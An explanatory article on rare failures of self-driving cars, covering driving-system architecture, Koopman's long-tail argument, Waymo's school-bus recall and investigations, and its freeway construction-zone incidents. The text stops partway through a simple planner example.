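# Rare failures of self-driving cars and the difficulty of driving without human supervision

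## How a driverless car works and why rare situations matter

A self-driving car has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all the driving while the system is on. Several companies now run such cars as taxis with nobody at the wheel. One of them, Google's sister company Waymo, had covered more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026).

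Most driving is routine, and self-driving cars handle it well. They still fail in situations that any one car rarely encounters but a large fleet encounters all the time, such as a freeway lane closed for repairs, a flooded road or a school bus letting children off. Whether a car can safely drive without human supervision depends largely on how often its driving system fails in these situations and whether its makers can fix the failures faster than new ones appear.

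### From the sensors to the steering

A driverless car is approaching a junction with traffic lights, where its route turns left across oncoming traffic. Its cameras record the scene in colour. Its lidar measures the distance and shape of surrounding objects by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and its radar measures distance and speed using radio waves. The part of the system called perception turns these readings into a compact description of the objects, lanes, signals and free space at the junction.

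*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a Waymo study by Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), gives an example of such a description. The description includes each nearby road user's position, heading, speed and outer dimensions over the past few seconds. It represents the road as short line segments, each with a type, and gives the state of every traffic light with a figure for how certain that reading is. The later stages don't receive anything that perception leaves out. If perception records a police officer in the middle of the junction only as a box of a certain height, the planning stage has no information about the officer's raised hand.

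Prediction estimates what other road users will do next. An oncoming van may keep going or slow down to turn; a pedestrian on the far kerb may step out, and if so the van will probably brake. Because these movements depend on one another, Baniodeh and colleagues have one model forecast eight road users together. It takes five seconds of history and generates eleven seconds of future, much as a language model generates text. For each road user it picks the next small movement from a fixed vocabulary of movements, adds the picks to the history and picks again. With S for the scene and A_t for everyone's movements at step t, the probability of a whole future is a product of such steps:

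p(A_1, …, A_T | S) = ∏ p(A_t | A_1, …, A_(t−1), S), for t from 1 to T.

Running the model many times gives many possible futures for the junction. The van yields in some of them and drives straight on in others.

Planning chooses the car's own path and speed. In the study's simulated drives, the model received the intended route as an extra input and sampled 128 candidate paths for the car. A simple rule then picked the candidate closest on average to all the others, with a bonus for progress along the route. The simulated car followed that path for a tenth of a second before the cycle ran again. On a real car, a further stage, control, turns the chosen path into steering, acceleration and braking. The system therefore makes a left turn through a stream of small choices rather than a single decision, and a wrong reading of the van affects each choice until perception or prediction corrects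 it.

### One trained network in place of the stages

Engineers have traditionally built these parts separately. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the chipmaker NVIDIA, points out that information is lost at each hand-over and that errors compound from one stage to the next. An end-to-end model avoids the hand-overs by using one trained network to go from sensor data to a planned path. The study's model takes camera images, the car's current motion and a navigation command that gives the distance and angle of a turn. It returns fifteen points that trace the car's path over the next three seconds. The network has learned from thousands of hours of recorded driving, in which drivers waited for oncoming traffic, so at the junction it produces a path like theirs without an engineer having written a rule about giving way to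 the van.

The officer's raised hand can now influence the path, because the plan no longer depends on an engineer's list of object types. But it will do so reliably only if the training recordings included enough raised hands, and recordings of good driving show mostly routine driving. In NVIDIA's selection, 91.8% of the examples were lane keeping, 5.2% were turns and 3% were lane changes. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) points out that expert recordings also contain many successful manoeuvres but few failures or recoveries. A network trained on them learns what a good driver did, but little about which nearby alternatives would have ended in a crash.

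Engineers also lose an easy way to locate faults. One substitute is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, used probes to recover where driving networks expected surrounding vehicles to be one to four seconds later. More training data improved the networks' driving in simulation and helped them ignore distant traffic. In near-collisions, though, the networks registered the dangerous vehicle too late to use it in planning. When the researchers removed other vehicles at random, which ought to make driving easier, performance fell, so the networks were partly relying on surrounding traffic as a cue. Correcting a mistaken prediction inside the network often made its planned path safer.

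The result does not transfer directly to cars in service, because these research models received a ready-made list of vehicles instead of camera images, and the scenes for two of the three model types excluded traffic lights. It is still a reason to be cautious about average scores, which can look good even when the network is too late in identifying the one vehicle that matters.

Cars in service tend to combine the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that the company trains end to end but that still represents objects and lanes explicitly, so that other software can check them. A fast module fuses camera, lidar and radar data. Alongside it, a vision-language model, which is a network trained on both images and text, interprets rare and complicated scenes. Waymo built this model using Google's Gemini. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle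 on fire in the road ahead. The lanes may be clear enough to drive past, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round. A decoder uses the output of both to predict other road users' behaviour and generate paths for the car. Waymo keeps the fast module because "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car, as its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov put it in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. According to the same article, Tesla and the developer Wayve describe their systems in similar terms.

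Before a Waymo car follows a path, a separate layer of onboard software verifies it. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, described the general idea in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk at a NASA workshop. An untrusted "doer" proposes actions, and a much simpler "checker", which engineers can verify by traditional methods, blocks the unsafe ones. Koopman said perception is the hardest part to assure. A checker can reject a path that runs through a detected pedestrian, but it can't protect a pedestrian whom the perception system failed to report.

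### Levels, operating domains and outside help

These systems are usually classified by the levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE is an association of engineers, and the international standards body ISO published an equivalent text under the same title in 2021. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. Level 1 software handles either steering or speed, and Level 2 software handles both, while the driver watches the road and steps in when needed. A Level 3 system does all the driving, and the person may stop watching but must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person, because it can stop the car by itself when it cannot go on. A Level 5 system has no restrictions on where or when it may drive, except in conditions that a competent human couldn't handle either, such as a white-out snowstorm or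 a flood.

In supervised driving, or Level 2, a human in the car watches and must step in when the system errs. In unsupervised driving, nobody in the car is responsible for catching errors, and a robotaxi that drives this way is Level 4. The level describes how the manufacturer intends to divide the work between person and machine, not how well the system drives. A Level 2 system that drives for weeks without a mistake is still Level 2. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have been Level 4 for decades.

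A level therefore means little without the operating domain (formally, the operational design domain), which is the set of roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather the system is designed for. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only within a military base, by day, at no more than 25 mph. A narrow domain removes many hazards, which is why the airport shuttle is easy. But it only rules out whole categories of conditions, such as night driving, and much can still happen on an approved street at an approved hour. In one SAE example, a car needs help because it meets unannounced roadworks inside its operating domain.

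At that moment, the car can use remote assistance or make a safe stop. In remote assistance, a distant human gives the car information or advice while it keeps driving itself. SAE gives the example of a car that stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. This differs from remote driving, in which the distant human steers and controls the speed directly. A safe stop, which SAE calls a "minimal risk condition", is the state a car brings itself to when it cannot continue. The car may pull onto the shoulder or halt in its lane.

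Neither provision helps unless the system detects that something is wrong. Machine learning is generally bad at this, according to Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, and tends to be over-confident in exactly the situations for which it has had too little training.

### The long tail

Koopman defines an edge case as a situation under-represented in a system's training, whether or not people find it unusual. Companies often use the term to describe an embarrassing failure as too unusual to count. Heavy parkas are ordinary in winter, but they are an edge case for a system trained only on data collected in summer. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. He accepts that, under his definition, every mistake a driving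 system makes is an edge case, barring an equipment fault. The term therefore doesn't excuse a failure, and it is little help in predicting which situation will cause trouble next.

Koopman pictures training data as clusters of points. Suppose one cluster comes from dry roads and another from wet ones. A road that is still damp after rain lies between the clusters, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters, where the system has nothing in its training to extrapolate from. The obvious remedy in each case is more data, and an engineer can guess from the clusters which data to collect.

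Other gaps are harder to see. Dry roads are occasionally slippery because of spilled oil or sand. The engineers meant to sample such conditions, but they are so rare that the sample missed them. Koopman compares this to estimating lottery payouts from a million purchased tickets. The sample would almost certainly contain no grand prize, though the grand prize is the most important fact about the lottery. Severe crashes are also rare per mile, but their consequences outweigh those of more common events.

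Finally, a scene can combine familiar elements in a new way. Any good training set includes stop signs, poles and pedestrians. Suppose a person has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The car can tell the two cases apart by whether the pole is fixed. The worker's clothing or nearby cones can provide further clues, though the cones may be out of sight round a bend. A detailed map, which stores the locations of lanes, signs and signals, might also settle the matter if the car has one and it is current. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of objects, so Koopman regards the number of edge cases as infinite for practical purposes.

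Together, these situations are called the long tail. There are very many kinds, each rare, but together they occur often enough to matter. A made-up example shows why the number of kinds matters. Imagine one city with ten kinds of hazard, each of which a car meets once per 100,000 miles, and another with 10,000 kinds, each of which it meets once per 100 million miles. In both cities, a car meets a hazard every 10,000 miles on average, so the crash statistics might look identical. Now suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week, the figure that the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, gave for Waymo in October 2025 in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

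| | City with 10 kinds of hazard | City with 10,000 kinds of hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between hazards of any kind | 10,000 miles | 10,000 miles |
| Hazards the fleet meets each week | 200 | 200 |
| Fleet's meetings with one given kind | 20 a week | one in 50 weeks |
| Risk that disappears after engineers fix ten kinds | all of it | 0.1% |

The fleet meets about 200 hazards in a week of driving. In the city with ten kinds of hazard, that gives the engineers about twenty examples of each. In the city with 10,000 kinds, nearly all 200 are different, so even after a month of successfully fixing these problems, the fleet is almost as exposed as before.

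Koopman's 2018 talk made the argument with larger numbers. He reasoned that showing a car has no more than one critical mishap per 100 million miles would take a road test several times that long, say a billion miles. If the car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles and there are 100 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing turns up each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the same test turns up only 1% of them, and fixing those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. He called this limit the heavy tail ceiling. His summary of the accompanying position paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never reach acceptable safety, and that a car will also need a way to detect when it has met a surprise.

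The argument depends on how rare each kind of hazard is. In the city with 10,000 kinds, the fleet covers 100 million miles in 50 weeks and, if hazards arrive at random, meets about 63% of the kinds at least once. If engineers noticed every one and fixed it permanently, the risk would fall by nearly two thirds within a year. In Koopman's harsher case, where each kind turns up once per 100 billion miles, the same fleet would need more than 900 years on average to meet any given kind. Real roads could resemble either case, and Koopman did not claim to know which. His slide showing the real world as a heavy-tailed distribution has a question mark in its title.

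Regulators already reason from mileage this way. When NHTSA opened its inquiry into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, it had a media report of a single incident. It thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, partly because of how far the fleet had driven.

### The case for more data and larger models

Many developers believe that training on more data will solve the problem of rare situations. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who wrote that reality "has a super long tail of complexity" and estimated that safe unsupervised driving would require roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Tesla's fleet passed that figure in spring 2026, but a general unsupervised release still seemed far off at the time, according to Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack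 ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD*. This is stronger evidence against Musk's estimate than against the idea that more data will solve the problem.

The Waymo study by Baniodeh and colleagues provides better support. They trained models of increasing size on 447,000 hours of human driving. Prediction error fell smoothly as the amount of training computation C increased, following the curve L(C) = aC^b + L_∞, where b is negative and L_∞ is the error that would remain however much computation was used. Failures in simulated driving fell in the same way, also towards a floor. The study counted a drive as a failure if the car collided or made progress much faster or slower than the human driver had, so the count includes more than dangerous driving. The researchers could not tell whether the floor in prediction error reflects real unpredictability in traffic or limits in their data and in the information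 from the perception system.

Naumann and colleagues found that improving a much simpler network took more data. They estimated that a 1% gain in the accuracy of the predicted path would take about 4,000 hours of driving beyond the 8,192 they had, a 3% gain 29,000 and a 5% gain 273,000. A larger network needed 63% less data to match the smaller one, which supports the view that network size and data have to grow together. On a simulated highway, however, the distance the car drove before leaving the road stopped increasing at around one kilometre, after 256 hours of training data.

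Simulation might expose a driverless car to situations it rarely meets on the road. Waymo (2026) introduced a model that generates artificial camera and lidar data, and wrote that its system masters complex scenarios in billions of virtual miles long before it meets them on public roads. In one demonstration, the car evades a vehicle driving the wrong way. Koopman had objected in 2018 that a simulator tests only what somebody has thought of. A generative model weakens this objection somewhat because it can produce variations that nobody specified. But Waymo wrote in 2025 that no amount of simulation replaces the experience of fully autonomous driving.

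*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), a paper from the self-driving developer Mobileye, takes an intermediate position. It accepts that scale is necessary but argues that scale alone is far too slow. If error falls with the tenth root of the amount of data, cutting it from one in a hundred to one in a million takes about 10^40 times as much data. The paper also objects that training minimises average error. A fallen motorcyclist lying in the road is so rare that failing on every such scene barely changes the average, so training does almost nothing to correct the failure. The proposed remedy is software that finds a class of failures, names it, gathers or generates many variations and trains on those. With such tools, the paper says, the tail of rare situations is huge but "enumerable". Mobileye has a product to promote, but the point about averages holds regardless.

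Koopman expects the opposite. He thinks acceptable coverage is easily a decade away, if it is attainable at all, and he doubts that retraining reliably removes even identified faults from an end-to-end model. The second claim is easier to check because it concerns known failures. If the optimists are right, a system that has failed in a common, well-documented situation should stop failing there once its makers have collected the data and updated the software. Waymo's encounters with stopped school buses began to test this prediction in the autumn of 2025.

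## Stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta

A school bus stop is a common situation with a clear rule. While children get on or off, the bus flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. Every US state then requires traffic in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The rules for wider or divided roads vary.

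On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta towards the right side of a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, turned left and drove away along its other side. It passed near children who were getting off, and passed the stop arm and the crossing arm, a bar that swings out from the front of the bus. The incident led NHTSA to open its investigation, PE25013, on 17 October. Waymo's first explanation, carried by ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, was that the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible. The company also said the car had kept a safe distance from the children.

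The Atlanta case prompted the Austin school district to check its own recordings. Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said none of its bus drivers had reported a Waymo car (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, 2025). But the cameras on the buses had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, 2025). Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo must have known about the violations because it had paid every ticket on time. When the district raised the matter at a meeting in November, Waymo's representatives at first rejected its assessment.

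All 519 of Austin's school buses carry cameras. A district without cameras would have had to rely on reports from its bus drivers, and Austin's bus drivers had reported nothing. Austin's high count is therefore not good evidence that Waymo's cars behaved worse there than in other cities.

### How a change in prediction set a waiting car moving

Waymo gave a different explanation on 10 December, when it filed a software recall, a formal notice to the regulator that software has a safety defect (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Waymo's system already had a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a different method for predicting other road users' intentions, and by mid-September it had deployed this release broadly. The software could now classify a car that had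 stopped for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on to clear the way.

Waymo gave no worked example, but a hypothetical one shows how this can happen. Suppose a car has stopped on a narrow street, facing a bus that is letting children off. Perception correctly detects a stationary school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. Prediction then estimates what the bus will do over the next few seconds. With the old method, the bus stays where it is in nearly all the predicted futures, so the car isn't in its way and keeps waiting. With the new method, the bus pulls out through the space in front of the car in many of the predicted futures, so the priority-vehicle feature registers a conflict. Planning now has two requirements, to stay still for the school bus and to get out of its way. It gives more weight to the second, and the car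 drives past the bus.

A small change in the prediction can change what the car does. If the feature takes effect once the estimated chance that the bus is about to move exceeds 50%, a rise from 45% to 55% is enough to make the car go instead of wait.

Engineers call this kind of fault a regression, meaning that an update breaks something that used to work. Regressions are another source of rare failures, in addition to those in Koopman's account of the long tail. The buses, the streets and the priority-vehicle feature had not changed, but a change elsewhere in the software made a familiar situation dangerous. Regressions also make it harder to use mileage as evidence of safety. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, all of them driven with earlier software. A good record with one version is evidence that the next is safe only to the extent that the update leaves the car's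 behaviour unchanged, and engineers may not know in advance which behaviour an update will affect.

### The hotfix and the violations that followed

Waymo dated the first known case of the fault to 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta incident. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then went on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. The company found this case through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation for it. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while looking into a rise in such events. A safety committee decided on 30 October not to wait for the next regular release, and Waymo installed a hotfix on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo attributed 12 citations, dated from 25 September to 14 November, to the fault and told NHTSA that the fault had caused no collisions.

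With the hotfix, the system no longer puts clearing the way ahead of staying still for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo also mentioned other improvements around school buses, without describing them. The new order is a sensible repair because a wrong prediction about the bus should no longer make the car move. But it applies only when the system detects that the bus's signals are active, so the car could still move if the system misses both the lights and the arm.

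In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) complained that Waymo's cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week and demanded that they stay off the roads on school days from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Narrowing the cars' operating domain in this way would have removed most of the risk at once, whatever its cause. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) whether it had stopped or would stop driving at those times, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) quotes a district spokesperson as saying that Waymo refused to suspend the service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the update had already made its cars better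 than human drivers around school buses.

The district's letter emphasized five violations that occurred after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to say that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence against the hotfix because they all happened by 14 November, when Waymo was still installing it, so the cars may have been running the old software. Later violations are stronger evidence. On 1 December, two weeks after the installation was complete, a car passed a bus that was loading students and whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* (2025). FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) reported more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, which brought the district's total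 to 24. Video of the 19 December incident appears to show a car slowing, but not stopping, while an adult and a child cross in front of it, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026).

Pickford's count of 25 tickets by early March allows a rough comparison over time.

| Period | State of the hotfix | Violations in Austin | Violations per week |
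|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 4 November | Not yet installed | 14 | 1.3 |
| 5 to 17 November | On some cars | 5 | 2.7 |
| 18 November to 12 January | On all cars | 5 | 0.6 |
| 13 January to early March | On all cars | 1 | 0.1 |

The rate fell, which supports Waymo's statement that its cars had improved. The hotfix's share of that fall is less certain. The third period includes Thanksgiving and the winter holidays. If the schools were closed for three of those eight weeks, the cars were still committing one violation per school week, not far below the rate before the hotfix. In that case, the large drop came only after mid-January. The table also omits how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus in each period, which would matter if the service was growing.

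### Violations that the August release cannot explain

Atlanta's count starts in May 2025, earlier than Austin's, so it includes at least one violation that software released in August can't have caused. The city's schools had reported six cases by 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* The count had risen to nine by late January 2026, as Blad reported.

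In some of the Atlanta videos, the car slows or stops briefly and then continues, much as Waymo described to the regulator. In at least three others, it crosses a double yellow line to get round the bus. A human driver might pass a broken-down lorry this way, so the software may have been treating the bus as an ordinary obstacle. Video from outside the car can't confirm this, because a car trying to clear the way for the bus might take the same path.

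Austin's figures also suggest that the fault does not explain every violation. The city's 19 violations began on or soon after 19 August, about a month before Waymo had broadly deployed the faulty release, and Waymo knew of no case of the fault before 22 September. Even if all 12 citations that Waymo attributed to the fault came from Austin, seven of the 19 violations would need another explanation.

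The software may have confused the stop sign on a school bus's arm with an ordinary stop sign, where a car should stop and then go. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all. He was describing what the cars did, however, and had no access to their software. If the software did confuse the two, the mistake resembles Koopman's example of the road worker holding a stop sign.

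These events are all the same violation under the law, but they can have several causes. The system can fail to detect the lights, detect but misinterpret them, interpret them correctly but give priority to something else, or request help from a person who gives the wrong answer. Fixing one cause leaves the others in place. This matters for the earlier comparison between a city with ten kinds of hazard and a city with 10,000, because what looks like one kind of hazard to a bystander may be several kinds to the engineers who have to fix it.

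### A wrong answer from a remote worker

In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began its own investigation. This federal agency investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot regulate. Its preliminary account of the 12 January violation, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), is the most detailed description of any of these cases.

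At about 7:55 in the morning, a bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane and no divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

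Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus then passed it in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car overtook it on the right and passed the bus. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles, five of them apparently driven by people, passed the bus without a crash.

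The driving system cautiously stopped and asked for help, and a person then gave it the wrong answer. This differs from the fault that Waymo described in the recall. Still, the software was unsure whether the bus's signals were active, even though they were on, it was daytime and the road was dry. It then drove on after a one-word answer, although the stop arms were still extended. A more conservative design could have required a second check before overriding its own decision to stop. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria by which either the software or a remote worker decides that a car may pass a stopped bus.

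According to Talk 1370, the NTSB is also looking at an incident two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route, and another on 25 March, when children were boarding. It has not yet determined a probable cause for any of the incidents.

### Collecting data in a parking lot

The question the car sent to Michigan suggests the system had trouble reading the signals on a bus. Waymo had been working on the same problem a month earlier. In early December, Hafezizadeh offered the company a parking lot and some of the district's buses. Waymo brought two cars, he provided seven buses from different manufacturers, and for four hours his staff did whatever the company's people asked. Waymo later described the session to FOX 7 Austin as a joint collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions".

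This is close to the remedy Mobileye recommends for rare failures. The first results were poor. Hafezizadeh said Waymo's cars committed "another two or three violations" after the session. The district dated three such violations to December and one to January.

But this doesn't show that the method fails, because four hours with seven stationary buses is very little data by the standards of the field. A parking lot also lacks much of what makes the situation hard on a street, such as oncoming traffic, children crossing and a bus half hidden by other vehicles. Engineers also need time to turn recordings into training examples and to test and release new software. Waymo was still "reviewing these learnings" in January, so the cars that passed buses on 11 and 13 December had probably not benefited from the session.

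By early December, Waymo had identified a cause, installed a fix across its fleet and said it was confident that its cars now outperformed people around school buses. But it was still gathering basic examples of how school bus lights look. The company may have been over-confident because it had found one real fault and assumed it was the whole problem.

### Whether the repair worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query, the procedure it uses to examine whether a recall has fixed the defect. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the hotfix. NHTSA will also examine what caused these later incidents. It has not found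 that the repair failed, though the query could lead to a new or wider recall.

The query covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than the recall. Neither the press reports nor the blog post explains the difference. Waymo may have retired some older cars in the meantime.

Most of the incidents came after the repair, but this is hard to interpret without the totals, which NHTSA keeps confidential. The agency had almost a year of driving to examine after the repair, but only about two months between the broad deployment of the faulty release and the end of the repair's installation. For example, if there had been 30 incidents in the nine weeks before the repair and 40 in the 50 weeks after it, most would have come after the repair even though the weekly rate had fallen by three quarters.

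The finding is also surprising given the public record. Austin's first 19 violations and Atlanta's first six all happened before 17 November 2025, and the two districts had reported only about ten more by the end of March 2026. For the later incidents to outnumber the early ones, NHTSA must have either left out many early ones or learned of many later ones that never became public. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA's filing lists only eight citations from Austin, so the agency evidently counted differently from the district.

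Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). If so, that is a real improvement on the previous autumn, even allowing for the summer holidays. But violations can go uncited, because a citation in Austin depends on a camera recording the car, a contractor selecting the footage and a police officer confirming the offence. The first case of the fault that Waymo itself identified led to no citation.

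Waymo claims more broadly that its cars are safer around school buses than people are. Human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses an estimated 42 million times a year in the United States, according to a survey-based figure that Blad cites from an association of state school-transport directors. By January, the Austin school district had issued more than 7,000 citations, of which 24, or about one in 300, went to Waymo. Waymo's cars did better than other drivers only if they made up more than one in 300 of the vehicles that met stopped buses. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped bus, but neither the agency nor Waymo has published the number. Waymo's chief safety officer has said only that its cars handle thousands of such encounters a week across the country.

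Pickford made a different comparison, noting that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas Waymo kept receiving them. This is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because a whole fleet meets far more school buses than one person does. But the comparison still has some force, because every car in the fleet runs much the same software, and a fix made after one citation should reach all of them.

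Waymo has also stressed that none of these incidents led to a collision, but there were too few of them to show how risky the passes were. Other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, according to NHTSA figures reported by FOX 7 Austin. If drivers made about 42 million illegal passes in each of those years, roughly one child died for every 12 million passes. A few dozen passes would therefore probably cause no collision even if Waymo's cars were no safer than the average offending driver.

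## Closed freeway lanes and people directing traffic

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, while it was installing the school bus hotfix. The cars used the same software and sensors as on city streets, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). Most freeway driving is routine because traffic on each side goes one way and there are no traffic lights or crossing pedestrians. Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human driver as a backup, as quoted in eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*.

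Speed is part of the difficulty. On a city street, a car that can't interpret a scene can stop and ask a remote worker, as the car facing the Austin school bus did. At 65 mph, a car travels about 290 metres in the ten seconds an answer might take, and stopping in an open freeway lane is dangerous.

Waymo had prepared for rare events by driving millions of freeway miles with employees and guests, generating many variations of artificial scenarios and, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, working out protocols with the California Highway Patrol. Within a year, Waymo had still reported at least 24 cases of its cars driving into closed freeway lanes or construction zones, and California had barred the cars from the state's freeways.

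### Missed signs in Phoenix, a gap between cones in the Bay Area

Waymo's first recall over these events, in June 2026, covered all 3,871 of its cars that could drive on freeways without a human. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), combines two different failures.

In Phoenix, Waymo cars failed to recognise signs announcing that a ramp was closed, drove past them and entered construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Road crews had planned these closures in advance, so the routing software could have accounted for them and chosen another way. The perception software could also have read the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of freeway closures.

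Those measures did not prevent the second failure. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into adjacent closed freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Knowing which ramps are closed is little help, because a car following a sensible route on an open stretch of freeway can still move into a closed lane.

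In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride that month from San Mateo to San Francisco. The lanes were merging and other cars were "all over the place". Slade saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. His account fits either of Waymo's reasons. The software may have steered away from the merging traffic into the emptiest space available, or it may have mistaken the closed lane for an ordinary clear one and accelerated to freeway speed.

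### Why a closed lane can look open

A human driver usually recognises a lane closure from several clues at once, but for a driving system each clue is ambiguous and some conflict.

A row of cones marks a boundary but does not show which side is closed. Drivers work that out from the start of the row, where the cones slant across the closed lane and direct traffic out of it. A car that joins from a ramp halfway along may never see that part. The gaps between cones can also be wide enough to drive through, as the Bay Area cars did. A system that treats each cone as a small obstacle to steer around, instead of treating the row as a wall, will find a clear path between them.

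A self-driving car has to match each sign to the right piece of road, but from the camera image alone, a "Ramp closed" sign beside a fork could apply to either branch. Flashing lights may belong to a road crew, a tow truck or a police car that has pulled someone over on the shoulder, and only some of these mean that a lane is closed. A common response to a vehicle on the shoulder is to move over a lane, which is wrong if that lane is full of workers.

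When cones close a freeway lane, the painted lines are still there, and the car's detailed map still shows the lane as open because it was open when someone surveyed it. The lines and the map are usually among the most reliable evidence the car has. The system has to let a few cones override both, but it shouldn't let a single cone that has fallen off a lorry do so.

Self-driving cars also can't depend on other traffic to show them where to go. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reports that in April 2024 a Waymo car in San Francisco pulled into a coned-off area by a ramp to US 101, and five more Waymo cars and several human drivers followed it. The first car could not reroute because its only other path was the freeway, where Waymo did not yet offer rides and still required a human driver. A company spokesperson described the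 coned-off area as "a safe location, out of the traffic lane". It was safe in the sense that a closed road has no traffic, but software that mainly looks for space without vehicles will tend to steer into such places.

### Ranking hazards

Software that fails to recognise a closed lane needs a different repair from software that recognises the closure but ranks it too low. In its filing, Waymo doesn't name the "other freeway hazards" or describe how the software weighs them, but a simplified planner can illustrate the principle.

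Suppose the car is in an open lane and a lorry is merging into the space ahead. It can brake hard, or it can move into the lane beside it, which is closed. Let B be the penalty that the planner assigns to braking hard with traffic close behind. Let W be the penalty for driving in a closed lane, and p the probability, according to perception, that the lane is closed. The expected penalty for moving over is p × W, so the car enters the closed lane whenever

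p × W < B.

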